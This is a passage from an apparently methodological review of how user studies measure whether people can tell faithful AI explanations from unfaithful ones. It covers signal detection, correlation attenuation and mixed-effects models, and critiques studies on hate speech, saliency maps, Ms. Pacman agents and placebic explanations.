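H is the share of faithful explanations that the participant calls faithful, and F is the share of unfaithful explanations they call faithful. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the participant does not tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, and a negative c means they lean towards answering "faithful". Three invented participants, who each judge 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful explanations, illustrate the scores.

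| Participant | Faithful ones called "faithful" | Unfaithful ones called "faithful" | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 75 | 52.5% | 0.17 | −0.76 |
| Ben | 70 | 30 | 70% | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| Carla | 95 | 55 | 70% | 1.52 | −0.89 |

Ana correctly judges 80 faithful explanations and 25 unfaithful ones, or 105 out of 200, which is barely better than chance. Her d′ of 0.17 means that the two kinds look almost the same to her. If she saw one of each side by side, she would pick the faithful one about 55% of the time. Her criterion of −0.76 puts her cut-off about three quarters of a standard deviation below neutral, so she accepts an explanation unless it seems clearly wrong. The 95% interval for her d′ runs from about −0.22 to 0.55, so she may not be able to tell the two kinds apart at all. Her bias toward accepting explanations is much more certain, with an interval from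 about −0.95 to −0.56.

Ben and Carla have the same accuracy, but Carla is better at telling faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. She gets many of the unfaithful explanations wrong because she tends to answer "faithful". Accuracy also depends on what share of the explanations are faithful. If Ana judged 180 faithful and 20 unfaithful explanations at the same rates, her accuracy would rise to 74.5%, even though she would be no better at telling them apart.

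Separating the two scores is especially useful when a study tests a warning or a training course. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* used signal detection because earlier studies had found that training people to resist false claims may make them more inclined to call any statement false. A warning about AI explanations could do the same. Suppose that after the warning Ana calls 60 of the faithful explanations and 53 of the unfaithful ones "faithful". She catches 47 unfaithful explanations instead of 25, but also rejects 40 faithful ones instead of 20. Her d′ is 0.18, so the warning has made her more suspicious without making her better at telling the explanations apart.

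The formulas give no finite result when a participant gives the same answer to every item of one kind, because z is infinite at 0 and 1. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), in which people judged whether their teammates were AI, added 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total to avoid this. With that correction, a participant who accepts all 20 faithful explanations gets a rate of 20.5/21, or 0.976. The same study left "not sure" answers out of the calculation. This can raise the scores of participants who avoid the difficult items, so researchers should report how often participants answered "not sure".

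### Correlating ratings with ground truth

When both the ratings and the ground truth are numbers, researchers usually report a correlation. A correlation of 0.30 between rated and ground-truth faithfulness means that explanations one standard deviation more faithful than average get ratings that are, on average, 0.30 standard deviations above the mean. Adding two points to every rating leaves the correlation unchanged, so it reflects how well people distinguish more faithful explanations from less faithful ones rather than a general tendency to give high ratings.

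Random error in either measure shrinks the correlation. Psychologists describe this error through reliability, the share of the variation in a measure that isn't noise. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the formula, which goes back to Charles Spearman:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of ground truth)

If the true correlation is 0.30 and the reliabilities are 0.50 and 0.60, the observed correlation will be about 0.30 × √0.30, or 0.16. Even if participants' underlying judgments tracked faithfulness perfectly, the observed correlation would be only 0.55. Both the ratings and the ground truth need a reliability figure, since repeated prompts and different judging models can give different ground-truth labels.

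A researcher can reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation, but the result is unstable. In a simulation from *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no real correlation can exceed 1. It's better to reduce the noise by averaging several people's ratings. If one person's rating has a reliability of 0.50, the average of four has a reliability of 0.80, provided their errors are independent. The expected correlation in the example then rises from 0.16 to 0.21. Adding more raters can't raise it above 0.23, because the error in the ground truth remains. The averaged figure also describes a panel of four, while most users read an explanation alone.

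The formula corrects only for random error, so it doesn't help when the ground truth is for a different question from the one the researchers asked participants.

The correlation also shrinks when the explanations in a study vary little in faithfulness. If ratings rise steadily with faithfulness and scatter equally around the trend, halving the spread of ground-truth faithfulness would cut a correlation of 0.30 to about 0.16, even with error-free measures. A study that includes only moderately faithful explanations may therefore underestimate how well people could do with a wider selection. Choosing mostly extreme cases raises the correlation, from 0.30 to about 0.43 if the spread becomes one and a half times as large. Two studies can report different correlations for equally perceptive participants, so readers need to know the spread in each before comparing them.

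The result also depends on whether researchers pool all the ratings or calculate a correlation for each participant. Suppose three explanations have faithfulness values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. One participant rates them 1, 2 and 3, and a more generous participant rates them 5, 6 and 7. Each participant's correlation is 1, but the pooled correlation is 0.38 because the two participants' average ratings differ. Pooling can also create a correlation that no individual shows. If the generous participant saw mostly faithful explanations and the strict one saw mostly unfaithful ones, the pooled ratings would rise with faithfulness even if both participants rated at random around their own averages.

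Some users give higher ratings than others overall, so Hase and Bansal also analysed each rating relative to that user's other ratings. It also helps to calculate the correlation between ratings and faithfulness separately for each user, because an average near zero may combine people who rate faithful explanations higher with people who prefer unfaithful ones. But each user's correlation is imprecise. If someone who can't tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones rates 20 explanations, chance alone can easily produce a correlation anywhere between −0.44 and 0.44. A few high correlations therefore don't show that some users are skilled.

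### Repeated ratings

If 8 people each rate the same 100 explanations, the study has 800 ratings but only 100 explanations, each with one ground-truth value. The ratings are not independent, because an unfaithful explanation that is unusually well written may receive high ratings from all 8 people for that reason.

Around a correlation of zero, the 95% interval is about ±0.07 for 800 independent observations and ±0.20 for 100, so a correlation of 0.10 would be statistically significant with 800 observations but not with 100. The right interval depends on how much people's ratings of the same explanation agree for reasons other than its faithfulness. If such shared reactions account for 30% of the remaining variation, the 800 ratings carry about as much information as 258 independent ones, and the interval is about ±0.12. This calculation ignores differences between people, and 8 people are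 too few to show how much users in general vary.

A mixed-effects model handles both kinds of repetition. For a rating study, it could take this form:

rating = average + slope × faithfulness + person's generosity + person's own change in slope × faithfulness + explanation's appeal + noise

The slope measures how much ratings rise with faithfulness, which is what the researcher wants to know. The terms for the person and the explanation are random effects, which treat the people and explanations in the study as samples from larger groups. The researcher needs random effects for people to tell whether the slope would hold for new users. Without random effects for explanations, a few oddly persuasive examples can pass for a general pattern. Recruiting more participants then makes the false result look more certain, even though more ratings of the same few explanations give little information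 about new ones.

Hase and Bansal repeatedly drew random samples of both users and test items from their data and recalculated the result each time to see how much it varied. Arora and colleagues split participants into cohorts that saw different test reviews, and included a random effect for cohort because some sets of reviews could be harder than others. A model fitted to data with one row per answer would also need effects for individual participants and reviews.

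### When a study finds no difference

A result that isn't statistically significant may mean that people can't tell the explanations apart, or that the study was too small or noisy to detect that they can. A confidence interval helps distinguish these possibilities because it shows which effect sizes are compatible with the data.

The study by Baer and colleagues contains an example of each. They decided beforehand that a drop of 10 percentage points in prediction accuracy, or two more errors in 20 trials, was large enough to matter. Accuracy was 1.9 points lower in the group with 55% correct highlights than in the group with 70%, and the 95% interval, from 7.0 points lower to 3.2 points higher, excludes a 10-point drop. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower in the 85% group than in the 100% group, but that interval, from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher, includes a 10-point drop. Neither difference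 was statistically significant, but only the first result supports the claim that any loss was too small to matter.

Baer and colleagues cared only about losses, so they used a non-inferiority test, which checks one direction. In an equivalence test, which checks both, the researcher picks the smallest effect that would matter in each direction and claims equivalence only if the data rule out anything that large. At the usual 5% level, the 90% interval must lie entirely within the chosen limits. If a correlation of 0.10 would matter, even an observed correlation of exactly zero needs about 270 independent observations to pass. With only 100 explanations, that result would be inconclusive.

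The same caution applies to checks on the study itself. Hase and Bansal found no significant difference in ratings between correct and incorrect predictions, and took this as a sign that users rated the explanations as instructed. But users gave explanations of correct predictions higher average ratings for both kinds of data (5.09 against 4.64 for one kind), so correctness may still have influenced the ratings.

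### A checklist for the design

- Manipulation check: confirm that the faulty explanations really are less faithful than the originals, using a test on the model, and ask a separate group whether the two sets are equally plausible. Attention checks don't do this job, even though *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) calls its own "Instructional Manipulation Checks". Those questions contain their own answers and test only whether people are reading.

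- Comprehension check: before the main task, make sure that participants can distinguish a wrong answer from a false account of the model. The husky and the snow would make a good test question. Baer and colleagues screened out people who failed twice before assigning anyone to a group, so the screening could not make the groups differ. Report how many people fail, since the results apply only to those who pass. *CoAX* (2026) excluded 165 in this way.

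- No-explanation control: find out how well people do without explanations. Baer and colleagues had no such group, and therefore can't tell whether their worst highlights were useless or actively misleading. Participants in the control group should see the examples as often as everyone else, because a second look may help by itself. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests piloting without explanations first, so that researchers can choose explanations that add to what people already know.

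- Preregistration: record the hypotheses, sample size, exclusion rules, analysis and equivalence limits before collecting data. Plans can still change if the researchers disclose it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that its incentives changed partway through a study, and labels the analyses that it had not planned as exploratory.

- Incentives: pay for correct answers where the task has them. In pilots for *ChatBench* (2025), average accuracy was higher with incentives in 19 of 27 comparisons. Rewards can also shift the criterion, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains, so a correct "unfaithful" should earn as much as a correct "faithful".

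## Asking people to rate faithfulness

If people recognise faithful explanations, their faithfulness ratings should rise with ground-truth faithfulness. Aziz (2026), in *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, tested this with software that labels online posts as hate speech and found almost no relation between the two. This is a master's thesis from LUT University in Finland, not a peer-reviewed paper. It tests the question directly, but its sample is small and its ground truth is weak.

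### The hate speech experiment

Eight participants judged 100 classifications. They saw each one in four forms:

- the label alone, from BERT, a language model that developers often train to sort texts into categories
- an explanation that GPT wrote on its own
- an explanation that GPT wrote after receiving BERT's label
- an explanation that GPT wrote from BERT's label and SHAP scores for the importance of individual words.

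Participants rated each form from 1 to 5 for plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness, giving 9,600 ratings in total. The posts came from three datasets, but only HateXplain includes human rationales, which are the words its annotators marked. Aziz used these words to define ground-truth faithfulness.

All three kinds of GPT explanation got higher ratings than the bare label on all three scales. Cohen's d (the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation) ranged from 0.48 to 0.67. When the classification was wrong, average trust was still 96% to 98% of its level when the classification was right.

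The correlations between rated and ground-truth faithfulness were all below 0.03, with p-values above 0.43. Adding SHAP scores raised rated faithfulness by a statistically significant amount, about 0.17 points, but participants got no better at identifying explanations that matched the annotators' words. Aziz had also expected people to rate the GPT explanations as more plausible than faithful. They did not do so consistently, and they rated the version with SHAP scores as more faithful than plausible.

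Aziz concludes that participants could not reliably distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, and that fluent language strongly influences how credible an explanation seems.

### What the ground truth measured

HateXplain's annotators were explaining their own reading of a post, so an explanation's overlap with their marks is weak evidence that it is faithful to BERT. The overlap is closer to a measure of alignment, which is how well the highlighted features agree with prior knowledge. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), a paper on laypeople's and experts' trust in explanations, uses that term and scores faithfulness separately, as the share of slightly altered inputs for which the explanation's simple model gives the same or nearly the same output as the real model.

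For the two GPT explanations without SHAP scores, GPT had no information about how BERT reached its label, so it could at best guess BERT's reasons. If the SHAP scores described BERT, as the design implies, only the fourth form used evidence about BERT. The extra 0.17 points may then be a small success, since participants gave their highest faithfulness ratings to the explanations that most deserved them. But participants may equally have been impressed by the numbers. A fifth form, with SHAP scores taken from a different post, would have distinguished these possibilities.

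The marks are imperfect even as a record of good human reasons. In *Is Explanation All You Need?*, Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024) surveyed 15 AI experts about explanations of abusive language. The reference explanations came from HateXplain, whose marked words were placed in a fixed sentence, and from a second dataset. The experts did not consider 38.55% of the references good explanations.

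A deletion test on BERT would have given a better ground truth. One of the measures in *HateXScore* (2026), which evaluates explanations of hate speech decisions, checks whether the quoted words affect the decision. To keep such comparisons fair, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses the same number of words for every type of explanation of a given text.

### How much a correlation near zero rules out

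Aziz reports two limits, a correlation of 0.03 and a p-value of 0.43. If both came from a single test, that test had about 700 observations. But 100 posts in four forms make only 400 different displays, so more than one person would have to have rated some of them.

If all 700 ratings were independent, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.03 would run from about −0.04 to 0.10. If people's reactions to the same explanation overlap as much as in the earlier example of eight raters, the 700 ratings carry as much information as about 230 independent ones, and the interval widens to between −0.10 and 0.16. At the reliabilities used earlier, an observed correlation of 0.16, the top of that interval, would correspond to a true correlation of 0.29.

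These are illustrations, since the real reliabilities could be higher or lower. They suggest that the experiment is hard to reconcile with a strong relation between ratings and the annotators' marks, but compatible with a modest one. The correlation would also be low if GPT nearly always quoted the slur the annotators marked, because ground-truth faithfulness would then barely vary.

The eight participants' faithfulness ratings were almost useless for finding the explanations that matched the HateXplain annotations. This is a little surprising, because people who rated by plausibility alone should have favoured explanations that cite the words other people find hateful. The result does not show that people cannot recognise explanations that are true of BERT, because the experiment never measured whether the explanations were true of it. Eight participants are also too few to show how users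 in general would do.

### High ratings for fluent text

The higher ratings for GPT's explanations are weaker evidence of over-trust than they seem. The bare label contained no explanation, so participants had little reason to rate it highly for plausibility or faithfulness. The comparison shows that people give higher ratings when they have something to read. To show that fluency misleads them, a study would need an equally fluent baseline text that cites the wrong words.

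The three scales may also have partly measured the same thing. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) compared written explanations with highlighted words for identifying fake reviews. People preferred the written ones on all six scales, with a Cohen's d of about 1.3 for both satisfaction and understandability. But the scales had poor discriminant validity, meaning that answers on one were hard to distinguish from answers on another. A participant in Aziz's experiment who liked an explanation may similarly have given it a 4 on every scale. The reversal with SHAP scores is some evidence that participants treated faithfulness and plausibility differently, at least in that case.

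If average trust in correct classifications was 4.0 points, then trust in wrong ones, at 96% to 98% of that, was 3.84 to 3.92, a fall of 0.08 to 0.16 points. That is a small fall after a mistake, although it isn't much smaller than the 0.17 points that count as a significant effect of SHAP. People can lower their trust in response to a mistake only if they notice it, and the labels for hate speech are often disputed. *HateXScore* gives an example of a prediction that counts as wrong only because it disagrees with the dataset's label, while the explanation scores well. Some of the "wrong" classifications in the experiment may have looked right to a careful reader.

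People don't always over-trust explanations, either. Di Bonaventura and colleagues asked their experts how useful and trustworthy they would find a system that explains its classifications, then showed them explanations written by four open models, including Llama 2, and asked again. On average, usefulness ratings fell by 47.78% and trustworthiness ratings by 64.32%. These experts were AI researchers looking at older models, often with a reference explanation beside the generated ones, so they had more reason and opportunity to find faults than ordinary users do.

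The same survey suggests why a faithfulness rating may not measure faithfulness. When the researchers asked what makes an explanation good, 73.33% of the experts (11 people) wanted it to be coherent with human reasoning, and 20% (three people) with the model's reasoning. If most specialists value an explanation for how well it guides their own thinking, they may rate it on that basis unless the question about faithfulness is worded very firmly.

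### Confidence and test scores

Researchers can check people's reports of their own understanding against a test with known answers. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested 100 participants on explanations of agents playing the video game Ms. Pacman. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to collect as much reward as it can. The researchers rewarded one agent for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, a third for surviving and a fourth for losing a life quickly. Participants saw an explanation of one agent's behaviour, chose its goal from the four and said how confident they were. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

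The table merges the two lowest of the five confidence levels into one group and the two highest into another. The correlations are based on the number of right and wrong answers at each of the five levels.

| Explanation | Correct overall | Correct when unconfident | Correct when confident | Correlation of confidence with correctness | Average rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
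| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 37.8% | 56.8% | 0.11 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 35.2% | 36.7% | 0.00 | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 33.3% | 27.7% | −0.07 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 17.5% | 23.9% | 0.05 | 3.23 |

Participants' confidence slightly predicted their accuracy for the videos but not for the rest. Towers and colleagues report that for the descriptions of the next action, accuracy fell with each step up in confidence. But the correlation was only −0.07 over 400 answers, which is well within what chance produces, so it is safer to conclude that confidence in these descriptions was uninformative. Accuracy was 28.6%, 28.7% and 29.7% at the three middle levels, and the decline comes from the extremes, where participants got 5 of 9 "very unconfident" answers and 10 of 48 "very confident" ones right. Participants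 were confident or very confident in 220 of the 400 answers and got 28% of those right.

Ratings would also have been a poor way to choose between the methods. Participants felt they understood the action descriptions almost as well as the videos, but identified the agent's goal about half as often with the descriptions. They rated the reward forecasts lowest, although these came second for accuracy. The forecasts ranked that high mostly because of one goal. Only the agent that tried to lose a life had negative rewards, so participants could recognise it from the minus signs, and they did so 50.5% of the time. The total time a participant spent on the questions had a correlation of 0.325 with accuracy, which Towers and colleagues call weak, but it predicted accuracy better than average confidence did.

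Each participant answered only four questions per method, and several said that the task or the explanations confused them. Participants also didn't rate faithfulness, and a saliency map may accurately show what influenced the agent's next move without revealing the goal behind it. Still, the study shows that people can feel they understand an agent when they can't say what it is trying to do, which is a reason to doubt ratings of understanding that aren't paired with a test.

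### Understanding before and after a test

People tend to overestimate how well they understand a mechanism until they have to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, after studying people's knowledge of everyday devices and natural phenomena. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for it in users of SHAP. Participants explored a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of default risk. Red and blue shading showed which facts about the borrower raised or lowered the estimate. They could also load other requests or invent a borrower and see the result.

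They then wrote an explanation of how the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions, and saw their results. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant knowing which features matter more than others and 7 meant knowing how much each value matters and how the features interact. A moderator joined 40 participants by video call, while 107 crowd workers did the study alone. The table gives the average ratings.

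| Rating given after | With a moderator | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their own results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Crowd workers rated their understanding higher after seeing the SHAP display, but once they saw their results, they rated it lower than they had before any explanation. They had answered 2.66 questions correctly on average, compared with 2.85 in the moderated group and 1.86 expected from guessing. Both groups had learned something about the model, but much less than they thought.

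The moderated group's ratings dropped after the writing stage, before anyone had told participants they were wrong. They discovered gaps in their understanding by trying to put the model's behaviour into words. This is better evidence of an illusion than a drop after a bad test result, since a hard enough test would lower anyone's ratings. The crowd workers showed no significant drop after writing. They spent 6.7 minutes on it, against 10.9 in the moderated group, so asking for an explanation may reduce false confidence only in people who make the effort.

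Chromik and colleagues had no group that took the test without SHAP, and the crowd workers' initial rating of 4.33 was already high, so it is uncertain how much of the overestimate came from the explanations and how much from participants' existing confidence. Timing matters when designing a rating study because people are most confident in their understanding right after seeing the explanation, which is when most questionnaires ask about it.

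### Trust in a medical image study

In a third comparison, *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) divided 118 people into three groups and showed them chest X-rays that an AI had classified as pneumonia or healthy. One group saw LIME highlights. Another saw heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the output back through the network to parts of the image. The third saw counterfactual images, versions of the X-ray altered so that the AI would classify them the other way. Participants predicted the AI's decision for 12 images and later rated their trust in the AI.

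The counterfactual group predicted far better than the LIME group (d = 1.55) and better described what the AI looked for, cloudiness in the lungs (d = 0.66). The two groups did not differ significantly in trust, and Mertes and colleagues suggest that the LIME users' trust may not have been justified.

But the published figures for this comparison contradict each other. The paper reports a t statistic of −0.29, which would mean the groups' trust was almost identical (a gap of about 0.07 standard deviations), and a p-value of 0.07, which would mean the LIME group trusted the AI less, by about 0.5 standard deviations. The figures for LRP have no such discrepancy. The LRP group predicted badly and trusted the AI significantly less than the counterfactual group (d = 0.58).

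The counterfactual group's advantage in prediction may also overstate how much better they understood the AI. If the lungs in a counterfactual image are cloudier than in the original, the AI must have called the original healthy, so participants could infer the decision by comparing the two images. The group's better descriptions suggest that they had learned more than how to make this comparison.

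Some self-reports in this study did go along with performance. The counterfactual group was more satisfied with its explanations than either of the other groups. It was also more confident in its predictions, but only when they were correct. Mertes and colleagues leave open whether individuals who predicted better also trusted more, which a correlation would show.

### Correlations in other studies

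Several studies have compared ratings or measures of an explanation's appeal with a measured score. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked people to infer from a language model's explanation how it would answer related questions, and defined the explanation's precision as the share of inferences that were right. In one case, GPT-4 said that it is hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same of pork belly, but it said the opposite. Precision for yes-or-no questions was about 80%, and it did not correlate with plausibility, which the researchers define by factual correctness and logical coherence. The precision measure was sensitive to bad explanations. When the researchers forced a model to justify an answer it had not chosen, precision dropped from 83.4% to 38.2%.

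Results for images and for internal concepts are similar. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024), people's ratings of image explanations had a "rather weak correlation" with ROAD, a faithfulness score based on altering parts of the image. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) examined explanations that describe a model by the concepts its internal parts respond to, and reported correlations of 0.0 to 0.3 between measures of faithfulness and measures of readability. These measures were automatic, although the researchers compared the readability measures with a user study. A correlation of 0.3 would make readability a weak clue to faithfulness, of little use for judging a single explanation.

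A weak correlation between people's ratings and one faithfulness measure may be due as much to the measure as to the raters. In one comparison in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, two such measures for text, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, had a correlation of 0.015. Ratings that followed one of them perfectly would therefore have had almost no correlation with the other. A null result is much more convincing if it holds for two or three measures.

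Studies have found high correlations, but for easier comparisons. On HateXplain, Di Bonaventura and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between the experts' scores and BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. Both the experts and BERTScore judged explanations against the same reference. The correlation was also calculated across whole models, which averages out most of the noise in individual ratings. On the same data, another similarity measure, BLEU, reached only 0.11.

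*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025), which proposes a way to explain why language models hallucinate, reports a correlation of 0.92 between its faithfulness measure and scores from language models acting as judges. Its check with people was small and informal. If the judges only read the explanations, the correlation could arise because both the judges and the measure give higher scores to explanations that look good. The explanations also correlated 0.89 with the model's own reasoning text, but this would be evidence that they are faithful only if that text were faithful.

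The clearest positive result concerns a different kind of faithfulness. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) studies systems that look up documents before they answer, and calls an answer faithful if the documents support it. Two annotators rated 50 answers, and their ratings correlated 0.96 with each other and more than 0.77 with an automatic score. The annotators could check each answer against the source text, whereas participants in the hate speech experiment had no comparable way to check which words had influenced BERT.

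## Replacing faithful explanations with faulty ones

Researchers can show faithful explanations to one group and faulty ones to another, then compare how much each group trusts or follows the AI, instead of asking for faithfulness ratings. The result depends heavily on how the researchers made the faulty explanations. Anyone can see that the word "of" is a strange reason to call a message offensive, but a highlighted insult looks sensible even if the model ignored it, and participants can't tell from the screen that the explanation is faulty.

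### Random words in tweets and hotel reviews

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) recruited 327 people online and asked them to label 15 tweets as offensive or not offensive. Participants then labelled 15 tweets described as "very similar", which were actually the same ones, with a classifier's labels beside them. After exclusions, 286 people remained in nine groups. Each group saw labels from one of three classifiers, with highlights on the four words that most influenced the classifier's label, highlights on four random words, or no highlights.

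Two of the classifiers were neural networks. One classified 97% of tweets correctly, and the other, trained on reversed labels, classified 3% correctly. The third was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word. The researchers made its weights cruder to lower its accuracy to 76%. To check the highlights, they gave each classifier only the four highlighted words and recorded how often it produced the same label as for the full tweet.

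| Classifier accuracy | Highlights | Same label from four words | Reported trust | Felt understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 98% | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| | Random | 74% | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| | None | – | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| 76% | Faithful | 100% | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| | Random | 77% | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| | None | – | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| 3% | Faithful | 97% | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| | Random | 72% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| | None | – | 2.0 | 2.9 |

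Random highlights lowered participants' reported trust relative to faithful ones only for the 76% classifier, from 2.6 to 2.2. This drop was statistically significant and fairly large (a Cohen's d of about 0.8). Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that the combination of wrong labels and nonsensical highlights clashed with what participants expected. For the 97% classifier, trust was lower with either kind of highlight (2.7) than with none (3.0). This classifier made only about one mistake in 15 tweets, so its users may have had little reason to study the highlighted words.

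The random highlights were also less faulty than they sound. They reproduced the classifier's label for about three quarters of the tweets, compared with half for guessing. Four random words out of 14 or 15 will sometimes include the decisive one.

With the 97% classifier, people who saw faithful highlights switched from a correct answer to the classifier's wrong one in 36% of possible cases, compared with 17% for random highlights and 6% for no highlights. Faithful highlights may therefore have been more persuasive than random ones, even though those two groups reported equal trust. But each participant had only one opportunity to switch, and each group had about 32 people, so the gap between 36% and 17% amounts to at most six people.

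Right answers also strongly affected people's sense of understanding. One of the two neural networks always gave the opposite label to the other, so they were equally predictable, and their faithful highlights passed the four-word test almost equally often. Yet participants rated their understanding at 3.9 for the accurate network and 2.5 for the reversed one. They seem to have been rating whether the answers made sense.

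In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, by contrast, random highlights made people more likely to follow the machine's label. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) used a linear support vector machine, which gives every word a fixed weight and sums the weights. The machine was right about 87% of the reviews, while people working alone were right about 51%, no better than guessing. In each condition, 80 people judged 20 reviews. People shown the machine's label with a heatmap of the ten most heavily weighted words followed the label 78.7% of the time. Those shown the label with the same number of random words shaded followed it 73.4% of the time, still significantly more often than people shown the label alone.

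People can usually tell for themselves whether a tweet is offensive, and may be put off by a highlight on an irrelevant word. Participants in the hotel study had almost no idea which words give away a fake review, so they had less reason to object to the highlights. The two studies also measured trust differently, one by questionnaire and the other by how often people followed the machine.

The 5.3-point advantage of the real heatmap shows that participants did not treat all highlights alike. Lai and Tan report p < 0.001, which is about what 1,600 independent decisions per condition would give. But those decisions came from 80 people, and some people follow a machine more readily than others, so decisions by the same person are not independent. If differences between people account for a tenth of the variation in decisions, the p-value rises to about 0.04.

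### Saliency maps that miss the face

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, ran a randomised trial with 1,058 online workers, who guessed people's ages from photographs. An image network's guess accompanied each photograph in most groups. Some groups also saw a saliency map, which could be one of three types:

- a faithful map of the network's own prediction, mostly marking the eyes, lines on the face, and the nose and mouth
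- a map from a second network, which the researchers had trained on photographs where the brightness of the background gave away the person's age, so that it often marked the background as well as the face
- a random map, with coloured patches near the edge of the photograph and away from the face.

All the age predictions came from the first network, and only the explanation differed between these groups of about 83 people each. The researchers measured trust as the gap between the participant's guess and the network's, so a smaller gap means more trust. The table shows the change in the gap relative to a group that saw the prediction without a map. That group's baseline gap in the statistical model was 3.7 years.

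| Map shown with the prediction | Change in gap, in years (95% interval) | Average error, in years | Rated clear and reasonable (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | −0.4 (−1.1 to 0.4) | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| From the second network | +0.5 (−0.4 to 1.2) | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Random | +0.5 (−0.3 to 1.5) | 8.7 | 4.71 |

Neither the changes in trust nor the differences in trust or error between the three maps were significant. Chu and colleagues conclude that the quality of the explanations was unimportant, but the intervals do not support so strong a claim. By the researchers' own account, the intervals are consistent with the random map reducing trust by up to 1.48 years, or 40% of the baseline. All three measures also favoured the faithful map.

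The trial was probably less sensitive than planned. The researchers calculated that they needed 546 guesses per group to detect a difference of one year, and they collected about 830. But each person made ten guesses, so the guesses weren't independent. If a tenth of the variation comes from differences between people, 830 guesses provide about as much information as 435 independent ones.

Some participants plainly did notice the faults. One who had seen maps from the second network called them "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another, in the random group, wrote that the AI had done a poor job of recognising the face, but that the ages sounded mostly right and so they had gone along with them. This was a reasonable decision. The network's average error on these photographs was 8.5 years, compared with 10.0 for people guessing alone, and a bad map does not make its predictions worse.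 Unchanged trust therefore can't show that people missed the fault. The ratings of the maps are more direct evidence, and the random maps still scored 4.71 out of 7 when their patches were not even on the face. (The question asked both how easy the explanations were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable, so a high score may partly mean that participants found coloured patches easy to read.)

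### Empty and invented reasons

Errors in verbal explanations can be harder to spot than errors in visual ones. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last. They told participants that an AI had made predictions from the artist's name, the country and the lyrics. No such AI existed, and the researchers generated the predictions so that half were right and many contradicted the participant's own correct answers.

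Half of the participants also received an explanation of each prediction. The researchers picked a random line from the lyrics, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asked it to explain why. The explanations read smoothly, but some contained details that showed they were unfaithful. One mentioned the singer's "emotive delivery" and the song's upbeat tempo, neither of which the AI could have inferred from the lyrics.

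Of the 23 people who answered questions about the explanations, 16 called them plausible in some way. Of those 16, however, five thought the AI had too little information, and one noticed that different explanations contradicted each other. Nobody pointed out that some explanations relied on information the AI did not have. Two people even said the AI based its answers on the melody or the instruments. Participants were asked only what the AI based its answers on and how plausible the explanations seemed, so some may have noticed the problem without mentioning it.

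The explanations had little effect on behaviour. In both groups, people switched to the AI's answer in about 8% of the cases where it disagreed with them. Ten people without explanations and seven with them switched at least once. Median trust on a scale from −2 to 2 was −0.55 without explanations and −0.22 with them, but only 31 people filled in that questionnaire. The group with explanations had also done better before seeing any AI output (70% correct against 63%), so the groups already differed by chance.

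Spillner and colleagues had no group that received faithful explanations, so their experiment can't show whether people respond differently to faithful and baseless ones. They describe it as preparation for a study that would make this comparison.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) compared a real explanation with a worthless one. It drew on a 1978 experiment in which someone asked to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the person asked to copy five pages, 60% of people agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if the person was in a rush, and 93% if the person only said "because I have to make copies".

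In the new experiment, 30 people with an IT background planned meals for an imaginary mother, using a mock-up of a nutrition app with no model behind it. Ten saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic explanations, which have the form of a reason but add no information. For example, the app asked for the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten saw fuller explanations that mentioned calorie intake and body mass index and stated how certain the system was. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother disliked salad.

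| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
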